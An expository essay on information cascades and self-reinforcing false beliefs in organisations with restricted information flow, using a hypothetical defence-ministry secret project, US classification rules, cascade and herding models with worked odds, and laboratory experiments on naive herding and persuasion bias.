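# Information cascades and self-reinforcing belief in organisations with restricted information flow

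## Learning from other people's conclusions when the evidence is secret

People in an organisation settle many questions of fact by watching their colleagues, and they usually accept an answer if those who ought to know seem to know. Since the early 1990s economists have studied how this habit can lead a group of careful people to the same wrong answer. They call one form of it an information cascade, a run of decisions in which each person rationally follows earlier people, whatever their own evidence suggests. Intelligence agencies, defence ministries and secretive companies complicate the problem because their rules often let people share a conclusion but not the evidence for it.

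A budget officer, an engineer and a security officer in one defence ministry could all come to believe in a secret project that does not exist. Each has heard the project's name. The budget officer once mentioned it to the engineer, who changed the subject, and she concluded that he worked on it. The engineer has noticed a large line with no description in her spreadsheets and assumes it is the project's money. The security officer has twice walked in on the other two and heard them stop talking. They assume he knows about the project because he keeps the lists of who may see what. None of the three has read a document about the project, visited a site or met anyone who has. If asked, any of them would say in good faith that it exists and name the other two as people who could confirm it.

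Nobody in this office lies, and this kind of reasoning usually serves people well. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and two co-authors review thirty years of research on it in *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), and they justify it on the grounds that other people often have valuable information. They use the term social learning for any updating of beliefs that comes from watching what others do, seeing how it turns out for them, or talking to them. An official who demanded the raw evidence behind everything her colleagues told her would get very little done. She would probably also be wrong more often, since most people who seem to know something do know it.

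Problems arise when people learn a conclusion without the reasons for it. In one of the survey's examples, patients waiting for a transplant refuse good kidneys because patients ahead of them in the queue did. The next patient sees the refusal but not the reason for it. The earlier patient may have had a medical reason that applied to nobody else, or may simply have copied the patient before.

A private signal is evidence that one person has and others cannot see directly. Bikhchandani and colleagues use the cascade model to compare two settings. In the first, everyone can see both the private signals and the decisions of those who went before, so shared evidence keeps growing and the group's belief gets arbitrarily close to the truth. In the second, people see only the decisions. The accuracy of the shared belief is then limited, and the whole group often settles on the worse choice, even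 though it holds the same evidence as the first group and reasons equally well.

### Weighing evidence by odds

Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, shows how much a colleague's behaviour ought to count. It is easiest to use with odds. Odds of 1 to 9 in favour of a claim mean one chance in ten that it is true. The rule is then a single multiplication:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

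The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The formula comes from writing Bayes' rule for the claim and for its denial, then dividing the first by the second, which cancels the overall probability of the evidence.

Suppose the budget officer puts the odds that the project exists at 1 to 9 when she first hears its name. She then finds a signed contract that mentions it. She estimates that she had a 40% chance of finding such a contract if the project exists, and a 1% chance if it does not (the contract might be for a cancelled plan or for something else with the same name). The likelihood ratio is 40, so the odds become 40 to 9, and the probability rises from 10% to about 82%.

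Without the contract, her only evidence is that the engineer changed the subject. She judges that he would do so 80% of the time if the project exists. But he is cautious and avoids anything that sounds classified, so he might well do it 40% of the time if there were no project. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds rise from 1 to 9 to 2 to 9, and the probability rises only from 10% to about 18%. If he were certain to change the subject in either case, the ratio would be 1 and she would learn nothing.

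The engineer's manner is an example of apparent knowledge, which consists of signs that someone knows something, such as a clearance, a confident manner or a refusal to talk. It is distinct from the evidence that person holds. To put a number on apparent knowledge, an observer has to guess why the person behaves that way. A contract also requires some guesswork, but far less.

The likelihood ratios of several pieces of evidence can be multiplied together if the pieces are independent, meaning that once we know whether the claim is true, one piece doesn't change the probability of another. In the simplest model in the survey, each person receives a private signal with the same probability of being correct. If that probability is three in four, a favourable signal has a likelihood ratio of 3 and an unfavourable one a ratio of 1/3. One of each cancels out, so only the difference between the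 two counts matters. If ten people started from even odds and pooled seven favourable signals and three unfavourable ones, the difference would be four, and the odds would be 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, a probability of nearly 99%.

An outsider who sees ten people all behaving as if the claim were true cannot work out the odds that it is, because the outsider cannot see whether they acted independently. If each of the ten acted on a separate favourable signal, the odds are 3 to the tenth power, about 59,000 to 1, but if nine of them copied the first, who had a signal, the odds are 3 to 1.

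### Everyone knowing, and everyone knowing that everyone knows

The officials hold beliefs about one another as well as about the project, and philosophers and game theorists have terms for describing beliefs about other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) starts with the example of a class whose instructor is going to be late. Every student may know this while thinking that she alone knows it. Once one student says aloud that the instructor will be late again, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This is called common knowledge, and its modern analysis dates largely from the philosopher David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969).

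Saying aloud what everybody already knows can change what people can work out. In a puzzle from the same entry, friends eat barbecued ribs together, and two of them get sauce on their faces. Each can see every face but her own. The cook announces that at least one diner is messy, and that he will keep ringing a bell until all the messy ones have wiped their faces. Both messy diners already know that someone is messy, since each can see the other. At the first ring neither moves. Each then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no messy faces, realised that the cook meant her, and wiped her face at the first ring. Since the other did not, both must be messy, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. Each could draw this conclusion from the other's inaction only because she knew exactly what the other had heard.

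The three officials have had no such announcement. Each has seen no evidence personally but assumes the other two have. If all three told each other that they had seen nothing, this would undo the belief.

The office has a false common belief, which is a false belief that most members of a group hold and that each thinks the others hold or know to be true. It cannot be common knowledge, because nobody can know what is false. It also needs only two levels of belief rather than an endless chain. Officials believe in the project, and they believe their colleagues are well informed about it, which supports the first belief. Their behaviour then reinforces both beliefs. An official who has come to believe in the project lowers her voice when its name comes up, and so seems to the next colleague to know about it.

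### How governments and firms organise secrecy

In an ordinary office, somebody would eventually ask to see the file. Secrecy rules make that request improper in some places and impossible in others. In the United States, the White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets three classification levels by the harm to national security that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage and Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage. The order was still in force in August 2025, according to the *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) from the Information Security Oversight Office, which inspects how agencies handle secrets.

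Classification levels reflect how much harm disclosure could cause, not how accurate the information is. A mistaken report from a valuable informant may deserve a Top Secret marking because its release would expose the informant. Nothing in the order justifies taking a marking as a sign that somebody has confirmed the contents.

Few officials can make original classification decisions; agencies reported 1,661 of them for the 2024 fiscal year. Everybody else who summarises or restates classified material carries its markings over into the new document, which is called derivative classification. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* gives the last published counts, for 2017, as 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for each original one. The agencies' figures were so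 inconsistent that the oversight office then stopped publishing them. Many derivative documents are also trivial. At one agency that reported creating hundreds of classified documents, inspectors found that most were email replies and forwards. Even if the count is badly wrong, most classified documents would still repeat material from other classified documents.

An author who draws on several classified sources must list them, which gives readers some chance of tracing a claim back to its source. When the Information Security Oversight Office examined 161 classified documents at five agencies in 2024, it found errors or discrepancies in 34% of them, and the most common fault was a missing source list. The sample is small and is weak evidence about the big intelligence agencies, since four of the five agencies mainly used secrets that others had produced.

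To get access to classified information, a person must have been found eligible by an agency, which is what people usually mean by a clearance, must have signed a non-disclosure agreement, and must have a need-to-know. The order defines need-to-know as a determination that someone requires specific information to perform or assist in an authorised government function. Being curious is not enough, and neither is wanting to check whether something is true, unless checking it is part of the person's job.

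ClearanceJobs' *How Many People Have a Top Secret Security Clearance* (2022) gives the last official total, for 2019, as 4.2 million people eligible for access to secrets, 1.3 million of them at Top Secret. Such totals include eligible people who have never received access to a secret, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Number of Security Cleared Personnel Grew in 2012*. A colleague can therefore infer from a Top Secret clearance that its holder may see some secrets, but almost nothing about which ones.

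Special access programmes have stricter safeguards and access rules than their classification level alone would require. Only a few senior officials may create one. Unless a statute requires the programme, they must first find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that the normal rules would not protect it. According to the Department of Defense's *Special Access Program Policy* (2024), the Pentagon uses these programmes for its most sensitive systems, technologies and operations.

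Intelligence agencies have an equivalent, described in *Controlled Access Programs*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. Control systems, such as Talent Keyhole, are divided into compartments, and those into sub-compartments. In general, a compartment is a body of secret information open only to people admitted to it by name. Entry requires formal indoctrination, a briefing on the rules, and a non-disclosure agreement, according to the glossary in ODNI's *ICS 2008-700-1* (2008). Officials can also cap the number of places or reserve them for particular people or posts.

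Even the existence of some programmes is secret. The Federation of American Scientists distinguishes acknowledged programmes, whose existence officials may admit, from unacknowledged ones, which they may not mention. For the most sensitive group, called waived programmes, a statute lifts the usual duty to report to Congress. When a member of the public requests records whose existence is classified, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has them.

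The three officials' belief is somewhat plausible, because large secret projects with blank budget lines do exist and people who work on them do change the subject. Someone with the right access could check whether the belief is true. The intelligence directive requires a central registry of every control system, compartment and sub-compartment, and the Pentagon keeps a single record of who has access to its special programmes, but the officials have no right to consult either one.

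Private firms use cruder versions of the same tools. American trade secret law protects information that has economic value because competitors lack it, provided the owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. A company that let every employee read everything would risk losing that protection, so firms have a sound commercial reason for non-disclosure agreements, code names, locked laboratories and teams that may not discuss their work with one another. Firms have no counterpart to the oversight office or the central registry, and the managers who decide what stays secret are often the people whose claims an employee might want to check.

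Secrecy of this kind bears on the question of how a belief that nobody has checked can last for decades among informed people. In the basic models, as Bikhchandani and colleagues stress, even a small amount of new information can dislodge agreement that rests on copying. In the office, one frank conversation between two of the three officials would probably be enough. An answer has to explain why that conversation never takes place, or why it changes nobody's mind.

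## How an information cascade forms

*A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows that a cascade can form from little evidence, using a model simple enough to work through by hand.

### Four officials and a radar

Suppose that officials in a ministry decide one after another whether to back a new radar, which at the start is equally likely to work or not. Each official has privately seen the result of one test. The tests err independently, and each has the same probability, p, of giving the right answer, where p is more than a half. Everyone can see what earlier officials decided, and in what order, but not their test results. The officials want only to make the right decision and gain nothing by agreeing with colleagues, and they know that their colleagues reason as they do. An official who finds the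 evidence exactly balanced tosses a coin.

If p is 0.7, a good test result multiplies the odds that the radar works by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a bad result divides them by the same number.

Ruth decides first. She has only her own test to go on, so she backs the radar if the result was good and rejects it if it was bad. Anyone who sees her decision can therefore work out her result.

Suppose Ruth backs the radar. Omar decides next, and if his result is also good, he backs it too. If his result is bad, it exactly cancels hers and he tosses a coin, so his approval is weaker evidence than Ruth's. He would back the radar 85% of the time if it works (the 70% of cases in which his result is good, plus half of the other 30%) and 65% of the time if it does not. The likelihood ratio of his approval is 85/65, or about 1.31.

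If Omar does back it, Lena, who is third, sees two approvals. Multiplying 2.33 by 1.31 gives odds of 3.05 to 1, or a 75% probability that the radar works. A bad test result of her own would cut the odds to 1.31 to 1, or 57%, so she would back the radar anyway, just as she would with a good result. The information cascade begins here, because her decision no longer depends on her own evidence.

David comes fourth and sees three approvals. He knows that Lena would have backed the radar whatever her test showed, so her approval has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives him no information. He faces the same odds of 3.05 to 1 that she did, and he backs the radar for the same reason. So does everybody after him. The thousandth official sees 999 approvals, but together they carry only the evidence of Ruth's test and, because of the coin, part of Omar's.

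The same thing happens in reverse if Ruth and Omar both reject the radar. If they disagree, Lena can tell that their tests gave opposite results, which cancel out. She is then in Ruth's position and David is in Omar's, and the process starts again. A cascade begins as soon as one option is two decisions ahead of the other.

### How often the group is right

Ruth and Omar make different choices only if their tests conflict, which happens 42% of the time, and Omar's coin toss then goes against Ruth's choice. Both happen 21% of the time, so in the other 79% of cases a cascade has begun before Lena decides. Ten officials make five such pairs, so the chance that they all decide without starting a cascade is 0.21 to the fifth power, or about 0.04%. Even if each test were barely better than a coin toss, that chance would be only about 0.1%.

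To find how often the group ends up right, suppose that the radar does work. Ruth and Omar both back it with probability p × (p + (1 − p)/2), or 59.5%. Both reject it with probability (1 − p) × ((1 − p) + p/2), or 19.5%. In the remaining 21% of cases the next pair starts afresh with the same chances. The probability that the group eventually settles on the right answer is therefore 59.5 divided by 79, or about 75%. In general,

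probability of the right cascade = p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²))

| Accuracy of one test | Cascade begun before the third person | Group settles on the right answer | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 75% | 51% | 1% |
| 60% | 76% | 63% | 8% |
| 70% | 79% | 75% | 18% |
| 80% | 84% | 86% | 29% |
| 90% | 91% | 94% | 40% |

The last column compares the group with one whose members can see each other's test results. A lone official with a 70% test is right 70% of the time. If a hundred officials could see all their tests, the majority result would be right more than 99.99% of the time. Officials who see only each other's decisions are right about 75% of the time, which closes 18% of the gap between 70% and certainty. In their survey of the field, Bikhchandani and colleagues show that this share never reaches half, however accurate the tests are.

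The officials' confidence also stays at 75% however many of them approve. They know that everyone after Omar was copying, so a long row of approvals gives them only about a third more evidence than one good test.

### Early movers and extra information

The order in which people decide can settle the outcome, which economists call path dependence. If the first four test results are good, good, bad and bad, everyone backs the radar, but if the same results arrive as bad, bad, good and good, everyone rejects it. The 1992 paper offers tonsillectomy as a possible example. Surgeons removed the tonsils of millions of children without controlled studies to support the operation. In England in 1938, some regions had half the national rate and others three times that rate, and investigators could find no explanation except differences in medical opinion. Local cascades could explain this pattern,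 but so could senior surgeons teaching their own habits to trainees.

A group can become less accurate when the first person to decide is slightly better informed than the rest. Suppose that Ruth's test is right 71% of the time and everyone else's 70%. If Omar's result conflicts with hers, he no longer tosses a coin but copies her, because her test is better. Everyone else copies her too, and the group is right 71% of the time instead of 75%. If Ruth's test were right only 69% of the time, Omar would trust his own result over hers, later officials would learn both results, and the group would be right about 80% of the time. Raising one person's accuracy by two percentage points thus lowers the group's by about nine. In their 1992 paper, Bikhchandani and colleagues call such a person a fashion leader, and they think it plausible that in practice the best-informed people often decide first.

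Mild overconfidence can have the opposite effect. If Omar slightly overrates his own test, he follows it whenever it conflicts with Ruth's decision instead of tossing a coin. If everyone else knows that he overrates it, Lena can infer both test results from their decisions, rather than Ruth's result and only partial information about Omar's. The group's accuracy then rises from 75% to 81%.

Public information can do harm in the same way as a fashion leader. If the ministry publishes a 71% test before anyone decides, Ruth and everybody after her follow it. She and Omar do slightly better than they would without it, but everyone from Lena onwards does worse. In an example from the 1992 paper, even a public signal that is right only 51% of the time does harm. There, private signals are poor, middling or good, and the first person to decide would normally reject only on a poor one. An unfavourable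 announcement is just enough to make that person reject on a middling signal too, so the next person can't tell which of the two signals led to a rejection. The next person's expected gain falls by about a quarter. But a sufficiently accurate announcement helps everyone, and any public evidence is useful once a cascade has begun, because people's decisions no longer add evidence.

### Banerjee's restaurants

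Banerjee (1992), in *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior*, independently reached similar conclusions in the same year. In his best-known example, 100 people choose in turn between two neighbouring restaurants. Everyone initially thinks restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one, and each person has a private signal of equal quality. Ninety-nine of the signals favour B, but the person whose signal favours A chooses first and goes to A. The second person has a signal for B, which cancels the signal she infers from the first person's choice. This leaves her with the original 51%, so she also goes to A. She would have done the same with a signal for A, so the third person learns nothing from her choice, and all 100 people end up in A. If she had followed her own signal, the third person would have gone to B and everyone else would have followed.

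Joining the queue is the best choice for her, but it keeps everyone behind her from learning what she knew. Banerjee calls this the herd externality, where an externality is a harm that someone's choice does to other people.

The main model in the paper differs more from the radar case. People choose among a continuous range of options, and exactly one option pays. A fraction α of people receive a tip, and each tip is right with probability β. Someone without a tip copies a predecessor. Once two people have chosen the same option, others follow them even if they hold different tips, because whoever chose it first must have had a tip and the second person's support counts a little in its favour. However, someone whose tip matches any option already chosen picks that option, because two tips would almost never coincide by chance, so it must be the right one.

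The group goes wrong if the first tip is wrong and somebody without a tip copies it before anyone finds the right option. The probability that nobody ever finds it, however large the population, is

(1 − α)(1 − β) / (1 − α(1 − β))

Banerjee's "A Simple Model of Herd Behavior" describes people who choose in turn and can see earlier choices. If half the people get tips and half the tips are right, there is a one in three chance that nobody picks the right option. If everyone chose without looking at anyone else, about a quarter of a large population would find it. Banerjee shows that a large group can do better if its first members cannot see each other's choices. Several rules about voting and speaking order are based on this idea.

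### Conditions under which no cascade forms

Cascades depend on decisions being too coarse to reveal what people know. Ruth can only back the radar or reject it, and by the time Lena decides, she will approve it whether her belief is 57% or 88%. If the officials had to state exact probabilities instead, the others could work out each person's test result, and the group would learn as fast as if the tests were public.

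A cascade can still form when people have a few more options. The survey by Bikhchandani and colleagues considers people who pick a number between 0 and 1 and lose the square of its distance from the truth, which is either 0 or 1. Each person's signal is 70% accurate. If the only options are 0, ½ and 1, a person with a favourable signal expects to lose 0.3 by choosing 1 but only 0.25 by choosing ½. A person with an unfavourable signal also prefers ½, so everyone picks it from the start and nobody learns anything from the others' choices. With five evenly spaced options, the typical error falls from 0.5 to under 0.2. But if the signals are only 51% accurate, even 49 options are no better than three, because the option closest to 0.51 is still 0.5. The error approaches zero only as the number of options becomes very large.

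Having many options does not always prevent a cascade. In Banerjee's model, a choice that is almost right earns no reward, so people do not adjust their choice slightly when their evidence changes slightly. They either copy someone exactly or choose for themselves.

Strong private evidence can also prevent a cascade. In the radar model, no test can shift the odds by more than a factor of 2.33. Economists call such signals bounded. Signals are unbounded if, for any given amount of opposing evidence, someone occasionally gets a signal strong enough to outweigh it. *Pathological Outcomes of Observational Learning* (Smith and Sørensen, 2000) shows that, with two possible answers and a limited number of choices, a group is certain to reach the truth in the long run if signals are unbounded, but can settle permanently on the wrong answer if they are bounded.

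The same work separated a cascade from a herd, in which everyone acts alike from some point on, for whatever reason. In an early draft, Smith and Sørensen (1996) summarise the finding as "Cascades might never arise, even though herds must". One of their examples shows the difference. Suppose each official's test gives a score s between 0 and 1. If the radar does not work, all scores are equally likely. If the radar works, high scores are more common, and a score of s has a likelihood ratio of ½ + s. The lowest possible score therefore halves the odds that the radar works, and the highest raises them by half.

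A cascade of approvals would need odds of at least 2 to 1, so that even the worst score could not change anyone's mind. Starting from even odds, the first approval raises them to 1.25, the next to 1.44 and the one after that to 1.58. Each approval moves them a quarter of the remaining distance to 2, so they never get there. An official with a very bad score could always still reject the radar. After ten approvals, though, the chance of this is only 1.4% even if the radar does not work, and it keeps shrinking so fast that sooner or later an unbroken run of agreement lasts for ever, sometimes on the wrong answer. This is a herd with no cascade. Bikhchandani and his co-authors call it a limit cascade, and in practice it looks the same as the ordinary kind. (The reverse can happen too. If an option becomes less rewarding as more people take it, a run of people may ignore their private evidence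 and then someone may rationally switch.)

If the test is changed so that a score of s has a likelihood ratio of s/(1 − s), which can take any positive value, each approval in an unbroken run adds exactly 2 to the odds that the radar works. The odds go from 1 to 3, 5, 7 and so on without limit, and after 49 approvals they are 99 to 1. If the radar does not work, the next official then has about a one in fifty chance of getting a score bad enough to reject it. A single rejection at that point moves the odds to about 2 to 1 against, because everyone can work out how bad the score must have been. A mistaken run of approvals therefore ends eventually.

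It is debatable how reassuring this is. The survey treats the choice between bounded and unbounded signals as largely a matter of convenience, because no data could show whether very strong evidence is extremely rare or nonexistent. Learning can also be so slow that it seems to have stopped. If private evidence takes even a little effort or money to obtain, people eventually stop looking for it, and learning ends however strong the evidence might have been. In a ministry where officials need a formal reason to open a file, that requirement probably matters more than the range of possible test scores.

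Somewhat better evidence does not guarantee a better result either. According to *Value of Information in Social Learning* (2025), one informative source of evidence can be more valuable than another to people learning this way only if the first allows arbitrarily strong beliefs.

The condition is more complicated for questions with more than two possible answers. Chen (2026), in *Herding with Multiple States*, describes investors who decide in turn whether to buy a share that may be underpriced, fairly priced or overpriced. Each sees a noisy estimate of which it is. Buying is a mistake only if the price is fair, because investors who buy an overpriced share expect to profit from the bubble. A very low estimate is overwhelming evidence that the share is underpriced, and a very high one that it is overpriced, but no estimate can establish beyond doubt that the price is fair. If investors start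 out sure enough that the share is mispriced, they all buy, whatever their estimates. Chen then adds a third choice, selling a small amount, which is best if the share is overpriced. For each choice, some estimates are now overwhelming evidence against it, and the group reaches the right choice from any starting belief. Chen also shows that with three or more possible answers the starting belief can decide whether a group learns the truth or settles on an error, which cannot happen with two answers and a limited number of choices.

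### Fragility

A cascade gets no stronger after its first few members, whereas agreement produced by social pressure or a taste for conformity becomes harder to break with each new member. In the radar example, the odds stay at 3.05 to 1 after any number of approvals. If the ministry then publishes one new test with a bad result, and everyone knows that this test is right only 57% of the time, far less often than any official's own, the odds fall to about 2.3 to 1. An official whose own test result was bad now puts the odds just below even and rejects the radar, while an official with a good result still backs it. This breaks the cascade, even one a thousand people long, because decisions again depend on private evidence and later officials can learn from them.

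A group that regularly receives such announcements ends up right. The 1992 paper calculates the outcome after 1,000 decisions when each private signal is 75% accurate and public signals of the same quality arrive at random. With no public signals, the group ends in the right cascade 81% of the time. This rises to 86% with an average of one public signal and 98% with an average of ten.

People may also abandon a cascade because they suspect that the facts have changed. In another of the paper's examples, private signals are 90% accurate, and after the hundredth person there is a 10% chance that the truth is redrawn. Half of the redraws leave it unchanged, so it changes only 5% of the time. But the next person knows that the cascade rests on very little information, so she relies on her own signal again, and the group reverses itself more than 9% of the time.

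Real examples of cascades reversing are hard to interpret. In one New Mexico village, the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from nothing in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% two years later. The corn yielded three times as much as the old seed, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. The reversal was fast, but they had eaten the corn themselves, which gave them stronger evidence than a slightly informative public signal would.

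### The limits on confident error

A cascade can be wrong a quarter of the time, but the people in it take that into account when judging how confident to be. Eyster and Rabin (2010), in *Naïve Herding in Rich-Information Settings*, show that this holds for rational herds in general. If there is a 40% chance that diners will settle on the worse of two restaurants, their average confidence cannot exceed 60%. If they settle at 99% confidence, they are right 99% of the time. Groups with bounded evidence are often wrong but unsure, while groups with unbounded evidence become sure but are almost always right. Fully rational models, they write, "do not in any setting predict frequent confidence in false theories".

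Bad luck could explain one confident false belief, as the one case in a hundred, but it is a poor explanation for beliefs that whole offices hold with near certainty for decades, despite contrary evidence much stronger than a 57% test. Either people there are counting copied opinions as fresh evidence, or something is keeping the contrary evidence from reaching them. In a secretive organisation, both can easily be true.

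## Cascades in the laboratory, and one report counted many times

Economists have tested the cascade model in laboratories, where they control what each person sees and know the right answer. Most of these experiments follow the design in Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters pick one of two urns at random. Two thirds of the balls in one urn are one colour, and two thirds of the balls in the other urn are the other colour. Participants take turns drawing a ball privately and putting it back. Each then publicly guesses which urn the ball came from and earns money for a correct guess. Participants know the earlier guesses but don't see one another's balls. The colour of the ball is a private signal that is right two times in three, and the guesses correspond to the officials' decisions about the radar.

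Cascades formed in most rounds where the early guesses made them possible, but many did not last. Goeree, Palfrey and colleagues (2007), in *Self-Correcting Information Cascades*, re-examined 45 of Anderson and Holt's sequences, each with six guesses. A cascade began and held to the end in 64% of the sequences, and began but then broke in another 27%. If everyone had followed the model, 99% would have contained an unbroken cascade. Participants guessed against the cascade more than a quarter of the time when their own ball contradicted it, and about 5% of the time, presumably by mistake, when their ball agreed with it.

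### Longer sequences

A cascade that starts with the third of six guesses has little time to break, so Goeree and colleagues ran 322 sequences of 20 or 40 guesses with students in California. The drawn ball indicated the correct answer six times in nine in some sequences and only five times in nine in others. At least one cascade started in every sequence, but only 25 had one that lasted to the end. The 40-guess sequences with the less reliable ball averaged more than seven cascades, each lasting about two guesses.

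Of the people who broke a cascade, 84% had drawn a ball that contradicted it, so those who came later had reason to take a break seriously. Wrong cascades were also shorter than right ones, because more of the people in them held contradictory balls. With the stronger ball, two people in three hold one when the cascade is wrong, but only one in three when it is right. The next cascade was wrong less than 6% of the time after a right cascade broke, and right more than 21% of the time after a wrong one broke. The groups therefore moved towards the right answer, but slowly, since nearly four in five of the wrong cascades that broke formed again around the same wrong answer.

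Goeree and his co-authors explain the pattern with two departures from the basic model. People make mistakes, and make them more often when the two options are nearly equally good, as they are in a cascade. People also give their own ball too much weight. The model fits best when participants treat their own ball as if it were about two and a half balls.

If Lena, the third official in the radar example, overrated her own test by the same factor, a bad result would divide her odds that the radar works by about 8 instead of 2.33. Her odds would fall from 3.05 to 1 in favour to about 2.6 to 1 against, and she would reject the radar. The true probability that it works would still be 57%, so rejecting it would be a slightly worse decision than copying Ruth and Omar. But David could work out that her test was bad, and the group would keep learning.

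Cascades lasted much longer when the private evidence was better. In one extra session, where the ball was right three times in four, 28 of 30 sequences had a cascade that held for the rest of the 20 guesses. A ministry with fairly good tests could therefore see fewer reversals than one with poor tests, although its cascades would more often be right.

Popularity can correct itself in a similar way when people choose among options they can judge for themselves. Van de Rijt's *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* reanalysed experiments in which information about other people's choices at first heavily favoured inferior options. In each experiment, the better options gained ground.

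### Do people follow others when they should?

Huck and Oechssler (1999) also found that people lean towards their own evidence. In *Informational cascades in the laboratory*, they asked whether cascades arise because people reason as Bayes' rule requires. They found little sign of this, and a simple rule of following one's own signal explained participants' guesses much better.

In *Limited Depth of Reasoning and Failure of Cascade Formation in the Laboratory*, Kübler and Weizsäcker (2004) charged participants a small fee to see a ball. Only the first person should pay. The second can infer the first person's ball from the guess, and her own ball could at most cancel that evidence, leaving her no reason to guess differently, so she saves the fee and copies. The third person, if she reasons this through, knows that the second guess adds nothing, so she copies too. Participants paid to see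 a ball far more often than this. Kübler and Weizsäcker estimated how many steps of such reasoning people carry out, and found that inferences became much noisier at each further step. Participants learned from the people before them, but mostly did not allow for those people having learned from others too.

The largest comparison, Weizsäcker's *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (2010), pooled 13 experiments. For each combination of earlier guesses and private ball, he calculated from the data how often a participant would have been right to go against her own ball. The average participant did so only when the odds that her ball was misleading passed 2 to 1, although it was the better choice once they passed 1 to 1. When following others was the better choice, most participants failed to do it and lost a good deal of money.

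Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) argued in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on that study, that it had exaggerated the bias. Weizsäcker had estimated the reliability of the balls from the draws that occurred, but participants knew the reliability that the experimenters had announced. Using the announced figures and a slightly different collection of 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, they found that the threshold fell from about 2:1 to about 1.6:1. Participants followed others 60% of the time when that was the better choice, compared with 44% in the original study, and followed their own ball 92% of the time when that was better. The mistakes also cost participants little money. They earned 87% of the maximum possible when they should have followed others, and 93% when they should have followed themselves.

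The same three economists then collected almost 20,000 decisions in a single experiment, *Do We Follow Private Information when We Should?* (2012), and found almost no bias towards people's own signals. The series as a whole suggests that people often give their own evidence somewhat too much weight and rarely too little.

### When imitation helps

Most urn experiments give each person one guess, whereas colleagues in an office watch each other for years. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026) came closer to office conditions in *Learning Through Imitation*, with 606 participants. Most of them played in groups of eight, and each game lasted 20 rounds with the same urn. In every round, each participant guessed the urn and then drew a new ball that indicated the correct urn 60% of the time.

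In one version, participants saw all the balls that anyone in the group had drawn. In another, they also saw everybody's past guesses. Participants who saw the guesses were correct more often, even though the guesses contained no extra evidence and could have distracted them or led them to count the same balls twice. They used other people's guesses mostly when the numbers of red and green balls were close, probably because they were relying on their colleagues' arithmetic.

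In two more versions, the balls stayed private. Participants who saw only their colleagues' guesses did better than participants who saw nothing, but groups of eight did no better than groups of four. This was consistent with an earlier theoretical result. When all the balls and guesses were public, larger groups did better. The budget officer in the defence ministry may therefore gain very little from learning that four more colleagues believe in the secret project if she cannot learn why.

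Wrong cascades were a modest problem in these experiments and often corrected themselves, but every participant had private evidence, knew how reliable everyone's evidence was and knew the order in which people had guessed. None of the three officials who believe in the secret project has any direct evidence about it. Cascades in the laboratory break when participants give their own evidence too much weight, which these officials cannot do. They have only their colleagues' views, so much depends on how well they combine them.

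### Naive herding

Eyster and Rabin, who showed in their 2010 paper that rational herds are seldom confidently wrong, also modelled people who take every earlier choice to reflect only the chooser's private evidence, overlooking that earlier people were copying too. They call the result naive herding.

Suppose the ministry asks its officials to state in turn how strongly the evidence favours the radar, measured as the number of good tests minus the number of bad ones. If everyone reasons correctly, each official adds her own test to the last figure, which already includes all the earlier tests. A naive official adds her own test to the sum of all the earlier figures. Ruth's test is in her own figure and also in Omar's, so Lena counts it twice. David counts it four times, the next official eight times, and the tenth 256 times. The tenth also counts Omar's test 128 times and Lena's 64 times.

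If Ruth and Omar had good results and the next eight officials all had bad ones, the evidence would be about 160 to 1 against the radar. The tenth official's total would still be 256 in favour, and she would have no doubt that the radar works. Ruth's test outweighs everyone else's put together unless every later test contradicts it. A large group of naive officials is therefore right about 70% of the time, as often as Ruth is, and becomes practically certain either way, while a cascade of rational officials is right 75% of the time and remains only 75% confident.

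Agranov and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker that shows how much harm this can do. Participants moved in groups of four, and each group saw only what earlier groups had done. In terms of the radar, the four members of the second group each add the first group's evidence to their own, so their four figures together contain it four times. To get the right total, a member of the third group has to add up the second group's figures and subtract three times the first group's total. If she adds everything up instead, she counts the first group's evidence five times. Participants hardly ever subtracted, and on average they would have done much better if they had relied only on their own signals.

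Naive counting also does more harm when people see more of each other's guesses, whereas rational people gain from seeing more. Dasaratha and He (2019), in *An Experiment on Network Density and Sequential Learning*, compared sequences in which participants could see many predecessors (dense) or few (sparse). Seeing other people's guesses improved accuracy in both, but by twice as much in the sparse sequences. In the dense sequences, the first few participants had influenced most of the people a later participant could see, so their guesses reached her many times.

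Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues found evidence of a different error in *Information Redundancy Neglect versus Overconfidence*. Participants stated exact beliefs about the value of a good after seeing earlier statements and a private signal. The results were consistent with people overrating their own signal, but not with people counting earlier evidence repeatedly. A person can make both errors at once, because the first concerns how she weighs her own evidence against other people's and the second how she combines what other people tell her. Counting errors probably matter most when people can copy many others and have little private evidence to weigh against them.

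### Persuasion bias in networks

A similar problem arises when people talk to the same colleagues repeatedly. DeMarzo, Vayanos and Zwiebel (2003), in *Persuasion Bias, Social Influence, and Unidimensional Opinions*, modelled people who exchange opinions over many rounds and treat what they hear each time as new information. They called this failure to allow for repetition "persuasion bias". In their model, a person's influence on the group depends on how well connected she is as well as on how much she knows.

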